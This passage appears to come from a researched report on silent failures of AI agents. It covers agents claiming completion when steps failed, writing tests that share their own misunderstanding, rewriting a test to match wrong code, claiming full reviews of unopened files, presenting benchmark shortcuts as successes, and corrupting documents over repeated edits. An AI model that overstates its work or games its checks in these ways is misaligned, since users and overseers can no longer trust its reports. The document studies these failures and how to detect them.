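| All nine models | 65% | 57% | × 0.71 |

The second column gives the share of clean reports that were wrong, meaning the step had failed. The odds that a step failed are roughly half as high when Claude Opus 5.5 gives a clean report, and about a quarter lower when Grok 4.7 does. The two Claude models reported gaps in 68% and 52% of their failed steps, while the other seven did so in at most 37%. Even with the best model, about one in four clean reports was wrong.

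Readers learn nothing from an agent's report if the agent writes the same one whether it succeeds or fails. This happened in a small experiment by one person, who ran a browser agent on four simple tasks with two models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, 20 times for each combination. In 91 of the 160 runs, the agent reported success when a check of the page showed that it had failed. It never reported failure, and another five runs hit a step limit before the agent reached a conclusion. The experiment was very narrow, with tasks such as logging in to a practice website, and nobody else has repeated it. The result also depended on the kind of failure. When the experimenter deliberately broke the login session halfway through, Mistral Small reported in 18 of 20 runs that the login page had come back.

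Coding agents' reports of partial completion or failure seem more reliable than their reports of completion. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents, compares the agents' final reports with the logs and the delivered files. This evidence contradicted nine reports, and the agent had claimed completion in all of them. It contradicted none of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted partial completion or failure. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output on both practice cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. A harness could catch that mistake by comparing the delivered file with the last version the agent tested, without assessing the code's quality.

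### Tests that share the agent's mistake

Agents in the Multi-step SWE runs typically stopped once the public tests, or tests they had written themselves, passed. That sounds like good practice, and the weakness is easiest to see in a small case. The shop from the first section accepts returns for 30 days after delivery, but the agent believes that the 30 days start at shipping. To check its fix, it writes a test:

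```python
def test_last_day_of_returns():
    order = Order(shipped_on=date(2026, 9, 1))
    assert can_return(order, today=date(2026, 10, 1))
```

The test passes because 1 October is 30 days after 1 September, so the agent can truthfully report that it corrected the rule and that its test passes. But the shop would still refuse some customers too early. Fifty more tests like this one would not reveal the problem, because each would count from the shipping date.

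Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a layout engine, the part of a browser that decides where things go on a page. The engine passed every public test but gave the wrong size to floats, which are boxes that text flows around. Only two of the public tests involved floats, compared with 22 of the hidden ones, so "all public tests pass" was true but gave little evidence that the engine handled floats correctly.

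Zeng and colleagues compared failed runs with runs that passed the same steps and found that the main difference was what the agent checked its work against. In a task on TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, Claude Opus 5.5 built an existing conformance suite called BoGo from packages available on the machine, ran it, and fixed the bugs it exposed. Gemini 4 Argon tested its version only against OpenSSL, a widely used implementation, and failed. OpenSSL is also independent of the agent, but two programs can communicate successfully without reaching the unusual cases that a conformance suite is built to cover.

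When nobody has written a test suite, an agent can also find something independent to check its work against. Another task involved DWARF, a format that debuggers use to link a compiled program to its source code. In a passing run, the agent compiled the same programs with versions 4 and 5 of the format and compared the results. This comparison reveals an error that Claude Fable 5.1 left in place in a failed run. In a migration task, two agents upgraded a component called Guice without being asked, which changed how the application handled certain web requests. One compared the new behaviour with that of the original application, noticed the difference and undid the upgrade. The other, GPT-6 Astra, kept the upgrade and failed.

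This suggests that readers of a completion report should ask where the tests came from. If the agent wrote them, "48 tests pass" could mean that all 48 are based on the same misunderstanding. Without a second model, the harness can separate tests that existed before the run from those the agent added, and show whether the agent edited any of the old ones.

### Evidence that agents explain away

In many other failures, the agent saw signs of the defect and found a reason to accept them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, working on a library for 3D survey data, got "not a number" where the documentation specified 0. It accepted the result because the code inherited from the previous release did the same, and it stopped with more than three hours left. Qwen 3.8 Max was building a mail server that had to support a command for moving messages between folders. Although the specification was in its workspace,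 it wrote a test with the command's arguments in the wrong order, then changed the command to match the test. Claude Fable 5.1 ran a type checker, which looks for mismatched kinds of data, on a program it was converting to a newer version of Python. The checker flagged 11 methods, and the agent judged them acceptable.

A report that mentioned the 11 warnings, with the agent's reason for accepting them, would have let a reviewer disagree. The harness already has the tool's output, so it could attach every unresolved warning to the report, including any the agent would leave out. But large projects can produce hundreds of harmless warnings, and a reviewer will soon stop reading them. Showing only warnings that first appeared during the run would shorten the list.

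Agents sometimes recognise a problem and still present the result as a success. *BAITBENCH* (2026) sets machine-learning tasks that contain optional shortcuts that let an agent score well without doing the intended work. Agents took a shortcut in 681 runs. A language model read what the agents had written and judged that in 42.7% of those runs the agent had identified the shortcut but presented it as a successful strategy. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning may accept a bad explanation, as Anthropic found when it tested its own monitors on a past security incident.

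### False claims about real work

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use rather than benchmarks with hours of work per step. They sampled 435 reports from a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, and compared each claim with the log of what the agent had done beforehand. In 162 of the reports (37%), at least one claim contradicted the log or went further than the log could support. This figure isn't comparable with the 52% from Multi-step SWE, because it covers all reports, including those on successful work, and one faulty claim about a minor point is enough for a report to be counted.

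Yang and colleagues collected 339 claims that a developer had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, though the work itself was often genuine. One agent merged changes, ran 225 tests successfully, pushed the code and reported "Done", but it had pushed to a different copy of the project from the one the pull request was tracking, so the pull request did not change. Another raised the default number of search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything, but the search page still explicitly requested 100 results, which overrode the new default.

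In the first case, the developer found the problem by looking at the pull request, which still showed conflicts. The second error was in a file the agent had not touched, so it would not have appeared in a diff, but one search would have revealed it.

Some claims are wrong because the agent looked at too little of the evidence. One agent ran a tool that checks code for errors and kept only the lines of output containing the word "Checked". The remaining line showed that the tool had checked 236 files, and the agent reported "All clean". That line can appear whether or not the tool finds errors, and a later check found one. Someone who knew the tool could have spotted the filter if they had seen the command next to the claim.

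The developers needed a median of three more messages to correct the problem, and the agent's recorded work on the correction took a median of about six minutes. The means are higher, at 4.3 messages and 13 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. A developer noticed the error in every one of these cases, so the figures are little guide to the consequences of errors that nobody noticed.

The researchers also built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to list the claims in a report and compare each one with the log. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers just asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The detector's results are much more encouraging than those for LLM judges in customer service, though the model is newer and the question is narrower.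 The same team wrote the detector's instructions and the labels it was scored against, which may have raised its scores somewhat. The detector checks reports against what the agent did, so it would presumably not flag the statement that a returns test passed.

### Reviews of files the agent never opened

It is harder to verify what an agent has read than what it has written, because a diff doesn't show which files the agent skipped in a review. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five review jobs, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of a collection of mathematical proofs. The prompts also asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had received even one line found only in that file.

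By that generous standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 68%. In 53% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have reviewed everything. It didn't mention the gap in another 27% and disclosed it in the remaining 20%. Reports from different models misled readers in different ways. Grok 4.6 explicitly claimed a full review in only 10% of its incomplete reviews but didn't mention the gap in 66%. Claude Opus 5 made that false claim in 59% and disclosed the gap in the rest. A check for false statements alone would rate Grok 4.6 as more honest because it would miss the omissions.

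The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their reviews were incomplete missed even more, 77%, but their readers knew that part of the job remained. In a separate experiment with six of the models, requiring the agent to hand parts of the review to subagents (agents that work for the main one) led to more complete reviews, but agents that didn't finish were no more candid about it. For each model, at least 83% of the incomplete reviews still misled the reader.

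These rates probably overstate the problem in everyday reviews, because Smyth and colleagues designed the jobs to demand thorough reading after simpler collections of files failed to produce the behaviour reliably. They also refined the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Claude. This kind of false claim is unusually easy to expose, because the harness records every file the agent opens. It can print "opened 41 of 58 files" above the agent's summary and list the other 17. The count doesn't show how thoroughly the agent read the files, and in 18% of the runs where agents opened every file, they read less than half of the lines.

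### Patches that pass the tests but should not be merged

Tests that the agent neither wrote nor saw can still miss things that matter to the code's maintainers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured this in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026). SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, scores patches by running tests. METR recruited four maintainers from three of those projects to review 296 patches by AI agents. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

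Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted 68%. METR scored models relative to that figure, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even with this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or failed to fix the reported problem.

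Some patches from METR's agents passed the benchmark's tests without fixing the problem. These are closer to silent failures, because an agent could have cited the passing tests as evidence that its fix worked. A patch with clumsy style is not a silent failure, and an agent could probably improve it after a round of comments, which METR's agents never received.

The study improved on an earlier METR study, in which METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks. The two are not strictly comparable, because changes averaged over 500 lines in the earlier study and about 17 in the later one. The newest model in the March study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the result can't be carried over to the models in Multi-step SWE. METR found that maintainers' acceptance rose more slowly than test scores from one model to the next, but the difference largely disappeared when METR included only the models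 that were the best available at release.

### Training agents to admit failure

Agents may overstate their work because training has rewarded them for looking finished, in which case different rewards might produce more honest reports. Smyth and colleagues consider this cause plausible but did not test it. They note that when OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI blamed training that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure.

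The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and in the file-review tests they still misled the reader in 94% of their incomplete reviews. The training may still have helped, because nobody has tested a GPT-5.6 model without it, and one might have done even worse. Admitting that a task is impossible is also different from admitting to having skipped files in a task that was possible.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained models to give their main answer and then write a separate confession, which was rewarded for honesty regardless of how well the task had gone. If one reward covered the whole response, a report that admits to skipping two files might score lower than one that hides it. Separate rewards let the model gain on honesty by confessing without losing anything on the task. The trained models rarely failed to confess when they had misbehaved.

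The method has drawbacks. It requires a further round of reinforcement learning (training that makes high-scoring outputs more likely). *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) points out that the confession comes only after the misbehaviour, so if an agent confesses to deleting the wrong files, they are already gone. *Split Personality Training* adds that the confession training alters the same network that does the ordinary work, so in principle it could make the model worse at that work.

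A model can confess only to problems it has detected. Confession training might well help with the agent that accepted 11 warnings, or with those that identified a shortcut and presented it as a success. It would do little for an agent that misread the returns policy and wrote a test to match, because that agent hasn't detected its mistake. An independent check, if one is available, could catch all of these errors.

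AI companies now look for false claims of completion before and after release. According to Smyth and colleagues, the system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models) for Anthropic's Claude 5 family include scores for "false completion claims". Anthropic also acknowledges in the Claude Opus 5 card that the model can pass on a subagent's claims without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in its coding traffic. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that it has extended its alignment testing to longer tasks and impossible ones, though the testing "still has limits". In Multi-step SWE, Claude Opus 5.5 named gaps in its failed steps more often than any other model, but the benchmark cannot show whether training for honesty was the reason.

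A good honesty score for one version of a model may not carry over to the next. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model 20 times on an arithmetic puzzle, using the same procedure each time. The model initially tended to admit failed attempts, and the training rewarded only correct solutions. Across the runs, its final success rate ranged from 34% to 49%, while the share of failures it admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. In another test, the researchers changed only how the computer grouped the same calculations, which produces tiny rounding differences, and the share still ranged from 19% to 85%.

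Feng and colleagues suggest that a behaviour drifts like this when training doesn't specify when it should occur. They tested this with the phrase "Thanks for the question". When nothing in the prompt determined whether the phrase belonged, its frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across training runs. When they tied it to a marker in the prompt, 19 of the 20 models followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. This is mildly encouraging for methods that reward admissions of failure directly, such as confession training. The main experiments used models far smaller than commercial coding agents, and larger models showed similar swings but less stable accuracy. Even so, a company that retrains its agent and gets the same coding score can't assume that the agent admits its failures as often as before.

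## Documents that lose content over repeated edits

When an agent edits a document repeatedly, each edit usually starts from the result of the last. A treasurer might ask an agent to reorganise a ledger on Monday, convert the amounts to euros on Wednesday and add a summary on Friday. If the agent gets an entry wrong on Monday, Friday's summary will be wrong too. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how much of a document survives a long series of such requests.

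The DELEGATE-52 benchmark covers 52 kinds of plain-text professional document, including ledgers, recipes, subtitles, sheet music and crystal structures. Each of its 310 work environments contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), a set of editing tasks, and some related files that the tasks don't need.

### An edit and its inverse

Checking an edited document normally requires a correct version to compare it with. Laban and colleagues avoided writing one for each of DELEGATE-52's 2,125 editing tasks by pairing each edit with another that undoes it. Together, the two edits make a round trip. In one environment, the model has to split the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation, into separate files by expense category, then merge the files back into one in date order. If it does both correctly, the merged ledger has the same content as the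 original.

Each instruction goes to the model in a new session, so it can't look back at the original. The next round trip uses a different pair of edits and starts from whatever the last one produced, mistakes included. Ten round trips make 20 interactions. The score after k interactions is

RS@k = sim(original document, document after k/2 round trips)

where sim is a similarity between 0 and 1, usually written as a percentage. RS@2 is therefore the score after one round trip, and RS@20 the score after ten.

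The researchers wrote a separate similarity program for each kind of document. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. If a recipe comes back scoring 0.9 for ingredients, 1 for steps and 0.5 for tips, its similarity is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86. This 14% loss doesn't mean that 14% of the words are wrong.

### Results for 19 models

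In the main test, the models had no tools. They received the files as text and wrote out the new versions themselves. These are the scores for six of the 19 models. The last column gives the share of runs in which the document lost 10 points or more in at least one round trip.

| Model | RS@2 | RS@10 | RS@20 | Runs with a large single loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38% |
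| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96% |

By the end, the three best models had damaged an average of 25% of the content, and all 19 models averaged 50%. The 25% measures how much content was damaged, not how often an edit went wrong, although IT Brew's *Microsoft says LLMs degrade documents during long workflows* reported that the best models corrupted data "about one-quarter of the time".

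Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a domain if it scores at least 98% after 20 interactions. Python code is the only domain where most models qualify (17 of 19). Gemini 3.1 Pro qualifies in 11 of the 52 domains. "Ready" here means only that the code survives edits that cancel out, so this result doesn't contradict the coding agent failures in the previous section. On Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* benchmark, which tracks code quality as AI systems keep working on a codebase, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 have strict solve rates of only 14% to 16%.

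A short trial would have predicted these results poorly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had nearly the same score after one round trip but were 16 points apart after ten. The effect of document length also grows over repeated round trips. In a separate test of GPT-5.4 on five kinds of document, each extra 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 points after ten. At 10,000 tokens, which is not long for a business document, the final score was 60%. Removing the unneeded files raised GPT-5.4's final score in the main test from 71.5% to 77.8%.

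### Why the finished document looks fine

Most of the damage comes from a few bad round trips, not from the gradual wear that the averages suggest. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, losses of 10 points or more account for 86% of the damage, but 62% of its runs never had one. The other runs lost roughly 50 points each in these failures. Few documents therefore lost close to the average of 19%, since most came back with minor damage and some lost about half their score.

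The problem is easy to miss in a trial because only 6.5% of Gemini's runs had a large loss in the first round trip. Someone who tried one round trip on each of ten documents would have about a 51% chance (0.935¹⁰) of seeing no large loss.

Stronger models also make errors that are harder to see. Laban and colleagues separated missing items from items that were present but wrong. Missing items accounted for 70% to 73% of the damage by GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, the two weakest models, but only 22% to 27% of the damage by the two Claude models. A cook would notice if half of a recipe's ingredients were missing, but might not notice if the butter had changed from 200 g to 800 g.

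Here is a hypothetical ledger before and after an agent splits and merges it:

```text
Before
2026-03-02  Train to Boston   Travel   $118.00
2026-03-05  Workshop lunch    Food      $96.50
2026-03-09  Venue deposit     Events   $400.00

After
2026-03-02  Train to Boston   Travel   $181.00
2026-03-05  Workshop lunch    Food      $96.50
2026-03-09  Venue deposit     Events   $400.00
```

A treasurer who sees only the second version has no reason to doubt the train fare. The dates are in order and no entry is missing. If the agent has recalculated the total, it will match the entries at $677.50. In IT Brew, Shanti Greene, head of data science at the AI company AnswerRocket, recommends word-count checks for documents that aren't supposed to change. Those would catch a missing paragraph, but not the changed fare in this ledger. The next agent to edit it will also treat $181 as the real fare, because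 it won't have the original.

### Does the damage compound?

If a model kept the same share of a document's content on every round trip, one round trip would be enough to predict the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.8% after the first, so after ten it should score

0.968¹⁰ ≈ 0.72

Gemini scored 80.9%. Simple compounding predicts its score to within two points for the first six round trips, after which its losses slow and then stop. All 19 models finished above their predicted scores.

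Repetition probably explains part of this. Most environments have fewer than ten editing tasks, so the later round trips reuse earlier ones, and a repeated edit does less harm than a new one. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4 scored 87% after repeating one pair of edits ten times and 67% when the edits varied. Laban and colleagues suspect the main results would have been worse with ten different tasks in every environment.

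Averaging can produce the same pattern by itself. Suppose 80 documents in 100 always come back intact, while the other 20 lose 16% of their remaining content on each round trip. The average after one round trip is 96.8%, the same as Gemini's. After ten, those 20 documents are down to about 17% of their original content, but the average is still 83.5%. The average falls more slowly over time because the 20 documents have less left to lose, even though the model handles them as badly as before.

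The gap between 72% and 80.9% shows that the loss per round trip varies, but not that later edits are safe or that the model repairs earlier damage. When the researchers extended the test to 100 interactions for four GPT models, the losses slowed but continued, and GPT-5.4 ended at 59%.

### Objections to the test

Most people who delegate editing to an agent use one with tools, so the main test, which provided none, may underestimate current products. Laban and colleagues therefore gave four GPT models a simple harness with tools for reading, writing and deleting files and for running Python. After 20 interactions, the models scored 6 points lower on average than they had without tools. GPT-5.4 had one of the smaller drops, from 71.5% to 68.3%. The lower scores are surprising because models with tools could leave the unneeded files unopened, and mostly did.

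However, the harness had no tool for replacing a single passage. In the Hacker News discussion *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, the programmer Simon Willison objected that reading a whole file and writing it back is "just round-tripping with an extra step". The models could have made small replacements in Python, but GPT-4.1 used code for only 10% of its edits and GPT-5.4 for 45%. The experiment is good evidence that basic tools alone don't solve the problem, but it can't show how an agent with a proper editing tool would do.

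The harness also made the models read two to five times as much input, and models tend to become less accurate as their input grows. An IBM engineer gives the same explanation in IBM's *LLMs corrupt the documents they work on*. The article suggests breaking documents into smaller pieces and monitoring them for damage, but it does not test this, and IBM sells software for building such agents. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, published in May 2026, describes the benchmark as a stress test. It argues that production systems can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialised tools, but it does not measure by how much.

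A more basic objection is that few people split a ledger only to merge it again. The method can't test edits that can't be clearly reversed, such as improving the style of a report. It also can't show which of the two edits caused the damage, or whether the first was done properly, since a half-finished edit may be easy to undo. An LLM judge classed about 17% of the steps as only partly carried out, so some scores may be too high. But a person who looked at the document between edits might have caught some of the errors. The benchmark is strong evidence that these models damage content they should preserve, but a company can't use it to predict the losses in its own files.

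The newest model in the test, GPT-5.4 from March 2026, scored 71.5%, compared with 14.7% for GPT-4o, which is 16 months older, so later models probably lose less. More recent benchmarks with office files still find related problems. *DocOps* (2026), which has 210 editing tasks, found that performance declined substantially when agents had to keep track of more steps and preserve the document's internal structure. *WordEval* (2026) tested eight agent systems on edits in Microsoft Word, checking whether they made the requested change and left the rest of the document as it was. Many struggled even with single operations, and the strongest did worse when it had to combine several. WordEval uses documents made for the test, so its scores don't estimate accuracy on ordinary office work.

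### Changing one passage instead of rewriting the file

The simplest protection is to have the model write only the text that should change. Coding agents already do this. finisky's *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files* describes a tool that takes an old string and a new string, then replaces the old one in the file. If the treasurer wants to correct the price of the workshop lunch, the agent supplies that entry and its replacement. The train fare stays at $118 because the model doesn't rewrite it.

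An editing tool needs safeguards, because models sometimes add line numbers or curly quotation marks that aren't in the file, and another program may change the file while the user is deciding whether to approve the edit. The open-source tool *ctx edit.rs* can refuse an edit if the file's size, fingerprint or time of last change isn't what the agent expected. It can also save a backup first, and by default it returns a diff of what it changed.

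Replacing short strings works poorly for a job like splitting a ledger, where every entry has to move. The agent could instead decide which category each entry belongs to and have an ordinary program move the entries, copying the text exactly. The agent might still put a train fare under Food, but it couldn't change an amount from $118 to $181.

### Tracked changes

Word processors can record insertions and deletions inside the document, with the name of whoever made them, so that someone else can accept or reject each one. Suppose a landlord asks an agent to correct the spelling in a lease, and one tracked change looks like this:

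> The tenant must give ~~60~~ **30** days' notice.

The landlord can see at once that this changes more than the spelling. In a clean copy of the lease, "30 days' notice" would look normal.

Tracked changes are less helpful if the agent deletes and rewrites a whole paragraph. The old paragraph then appears crossed out above the new one, and the reader has to find a changed number among a hundred unchanged words. An agent that makes small edits avoids this, as does software that compares the two paragraphs word by word.

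Tracking also covers only the edits made while it is on. If an agent builds a new file, or changes the existing one with a script, the result may contain no marks, and a reader could conclude that nothing changed. It is safer to keep the original and have software compare it with the final version. Word's Compare command does this and shows the differences as tracked changes. Someone choosing an office agent could give it a copy of a long contract, ask for one correction, and run the comparison to check for changes they didn't request.

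Comparing only the words will still miss some damage. An agent might leave the text of a contract intact but turn an automatic cross-reference into ordinary text. If someone then inserted a new clause and clause 7 became clause 8, the reference would still read "See clause 7". A comparison has to include the document's structure to catch this.

### Changes in a spreadsheet

Suppose an agent has been tidying a spreadsheet of the treasurer's expenses. A cell can contain a formula but display only its result, so a useful comparison of the spreadsheet before and after the edits has to show both.

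| Cell | Content before | Content after | Displayed before | Displayed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B7, train fare | 118 | 181 | $118 | $181 |
| B20, total | =SUM(B2:B19) | 4310 | $4,310 | $4,310 |

The agent has replaced the total's formula with a typed number, so the total hasn't changed, which might reassure the treasurer. A working formula would now show $4,373. Comparing the displayed values would reveal the train fare but not the broken total, which also won't update after later corrections.

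Comparing spreadsheets cell by cell can produce too many differences to be useful. If an agent inserts a row near the top, every cell below it moves down and appears to have changed. Comparison software can avoid this by matching rows on something stable, such as an invoice number. It should also list the agent's edits separately from cells that only recalculated, because one new exchange rate can alter hundreds of results.

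All of this requires a copy of the spreadsheet from before the edit. In one task in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), an agent had to repair a lookup formula and keep evidence of the spreadsheet before and after the repair. Claude Code noted the original errors but began editing before it had collected all the "before" evidence, and it scored 0.45. With a harness that treated missing evidence as unfinished work, the score was 0.87. This is a single example, but software can easily prevent the problem by saving a copy of the file before the agent starts.

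### Comparing what the document means

Many differences between two files don't matter to the reader. Suppose an agent reformats a recipe and the ingredients change like this:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| 200 g butter | 2 eggs |
| 300 g flour | 150 g sugar |
| 150 g sugar | 0.3 kg flour |
| 2 eggs | 800 g butter |

An ordinary line-by-line diff would mark three of the four ingredients as changed. A structure-aware diff first parses each line into a name, a quantity and a unit. It then converts the units, matches the ingredients by name and compares the quantities. It reports one change, "butter: 200 g → 800 g". The similarity programs in DELEGATE-52 work in much the same way, but they produce a score instead of a list for a person to read.

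Laban and colleagues found that an LLM judge, though less work to set up, was a poor substitute for their own scoring method. They asked GPT-5.4 to rate how close the damaged documents were to the originals and compared its ratings with their own scores. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods put the documents in the same order, was 0.63. It fell to 0.47 for documents that were still about as long as the original. LLM judges tended to give high ratings to documents that looked similar to the original but contained serious errors, while measures of overlapping text penalised harmless rewording. These findings depend on the researchers' own scores being right.

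A parser that extracts only the names, quantities and units from a recipe won't detect that an agent has deleted a warning that the cake contains nuts. A comparison that ignores order works for ingredients, but it would miss cooking steps that had been rearranged. Each kind of document also needs its own parser, though many companies rely on only a few kinds, and free software already exists for formats such as calendars and sheet music.

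Ordinary work has no inverse edit to bring the original back, so even a good comparison will show requested and unrequested changes together. For some tasks, software can separate them by checking what should have stayed the same. After the ledger split, each original entry should appear in exactly one of the new files, with the same date and amount. After a conversion to euros, every amount should equal the old one multiplied by the exchange rate. Danjou, in *The Hidden Corruption Tax of AI Delegation*, recommends that programmers respond to the DELEGATE-52 results with the automatic checks they already use on human work, and these rules are similar checks for a ledger.

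Such rules work only if someone can state in advance what must not change. If a manager asks for a friendlier introduction to a report, software can confirm that the other sections are untouched, but someone still has to compare the old and new introductions to see whether a promise to customers has changed.

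## Analyses and scheduled jobs that return plausible wrong results

A diff helps when an agent changes existing work, but a lot of office and research tasks change almost nothing that already exists. For example, an analyst asks for a percentage, a scientist asks for a curve fitted to some measurements, or a nightly job sends a summary. A diff of such a run would show one new file or message, with every line marked as added. To find an error in the result, the reader has to know how the agent got it.

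### Code that runs and computes the wrong thing

In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) tested this kind of work in astrophysics, where they could compare the agents' answers with reference calculations and published measurements. They gave 18 tasks to CMBAgent, an open-source system in which language-model agents write and run scientific code. Fourteen used its One Shot workflow, which handles a request in a single pass without planning or review. The other four used Deep Research, which splits a problem into steps, assigns them to specialised agents and retries failed steps.

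The 14 short tasks rely on CAMB, a program that calculates what the cosmic microwave background (faint radiation from the early universe) should look like under given assumptions. Most ask for a curve. A run scores zero if it doesn't produce a file of roughly the right length and range. Otherwise its score is

score = accuracy of the settings given to CAMB × accuracy of the resulting curve

where both factors lie between 0 and 1. Rawat and Flek ran each task ten times on three systems.

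| System | Runs that produced a file of the right shape | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| CMBAgent with CAMB's documentation | 96% | 0.85 |
| CMBAgent without the documentation | 62% | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone, one attempt | 9% | about 0 |

The documentation raised the result from 0.15 to 0.85, a very large gain. The paper's abstract instead compares 0.85 with roughly 0, the result for a model with no agent software.

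The middle row matters most for silent failures. Runs without a valid file scored zero, so the runs that produced one averaged 0.15/0.62, or about 0.24, compared with 0.89 for the full system. Both systems deliver files in the same format, so a person who checked only that a run had finished and produced a curve would trust them equally. In about 47% of the runs without documentation, the settings were at least roughly right but the curve was badly wrong.

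Even with the documentation, CMBAgent nearly always failed two of the tasks. In one, most runs left out the option `raw_cl=True`. Without it, CAMB multiplies each point on the curve by ℓ(ℓ+1)/2π, where ℓ is a number that rises as the angular scale gets finer. At ℓ = 1,000, this made the results about 159,000 times too large, but the code ran without an error. In the other task, the agent correctly calculated how well a correction works at each angular scale, but then averaged the values into a single number when the task required the whole curve.

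In the longer tasks, agents made a subtler mistake by reporting numbers that the data could not determine. One prompt asked them to estimate the share of dark energy in the universe and the Hubble constant, the universe's present rate of expansion, by fitting the distances of supernovae (exploding stars). All four completed runs got the dark energy share right. But supernovae can't determine the Hubble constant without an independent measure of their true brightness, because a bright one far away looks like a dimmer one nearby. One run reported a Hubble constant of 69.99 ± 0.34 with no caveat.

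Rawat and Flek attribute that figure to the range of values the agent allowed, 50 to 90, but such a wide range can't by itself produce an uncertainty of 0.34. The data file is a more likely source, because its distances already assume a Hubble constant of 70. If so, the agent recovered that assumption and reported it as a measurement. Rawat and Flek also fault the agent for treating the constant as an unknown, but the prompt in their appendix asks for that, so the agent should have complied and added a warning.

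### One galaxy, five answers

Another of the longer tasks shows how a wrong answer can fit the data. The speed at which stars and gas orbit the centre of a spiral galaxy depends on how much mass lies inside their orbit. In the galaxy NGC 3198, the visible matter is too light to explain the speeds, so astronomers infer a surrounding halo of dark matter. The agent was given the measured speeds and the contributions of the gas, the disc and the central bulge. It had to find the halo's total mass and its concentration, meaning how strongly the mass bunches towards the centre.

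The standard approach is to try many combinations of mass and concentration, add the halo's effect to that of the visible matter,

speed² = gas² + disc² + bulge² + halo²

and keep the combinations that come close to the measured speeds. The difficulty is that the measurements stop well inside the halo. The published study that Rawat and Flek use as their reference reaches only about 22% of the way out. Within that region, a huge but thinly spread halo can contain almost the same mass as a smaller, more compact one.

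The prompt specified the NFW model, a standard description of dark matter haloes. In that model, the mass within a distance r of the centre is

M(r) = M × m(cr/R) / m(c), with m(x) = ln(1 + x) − x/(1 + x)

where M is the halo's total mass, R its radius and c its concentration. Putting the published values and those from one failed run into the formula gives the last row of this table. (44 kiloparsecs is about 144,000 light years, roughly where the measurements end.)

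| | Published result | Failed run |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | 6.8 | 1.19 |
| Total mass, in suns | 0.93 trillion | 7.9 trillion |
| Mass within 44 kiloparsecs, in suns | 0.25 trillion | 0.23 trillion |

The total masses differ by a factor of 8.5, but the masses within the measured region differ by only about 8%. The fitted curve looked acceptable, and the agent reported the total mass with an uncertainty of about 13%. It gave no warning, although Rawat and Flek consider a concentration of 1.19 physically impossible for such a halo. An astronomer might have caught the error from the agent's plot, which showed dark matter dominating at every distance from the centre, in conflict with the visible matter's contribution.

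Even someone without expertise could have found reason to doubt the result by running the analysis again. Across five runs of the same prompt, the estimated mass ranged from 10 billion to about 8 trillion suns, which makes an uncertainty of 13% hard to believe. One run reported that the range of acceptable values was stretched out, a sign that changes in mass could be offset by changes in concentration, but none flagged its answer as unreliable. Repeating the analysis probably wouldn't have exposed the problem with the Hubble constant, though, because every run would have started from the same assumption in the data file.

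A missing unit can also hide a correct answer. In a task about planets outside the solar system, one run reported "log M_b = 4.939" for the mass at which the relation between a planet's mass and radius changes. Rawat and Flek decided they couldn't compare this with the published value of 127 ± 17 Earth masses. It agrees with that value if the logarithm is natural, which gives about 140 Earth masses, whereas base 10 gives about 87,000, far too heavy for a planet.

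The One Shot tests used GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, and the longer tasks had only five runs each, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents.

### Databases that return part of the answer

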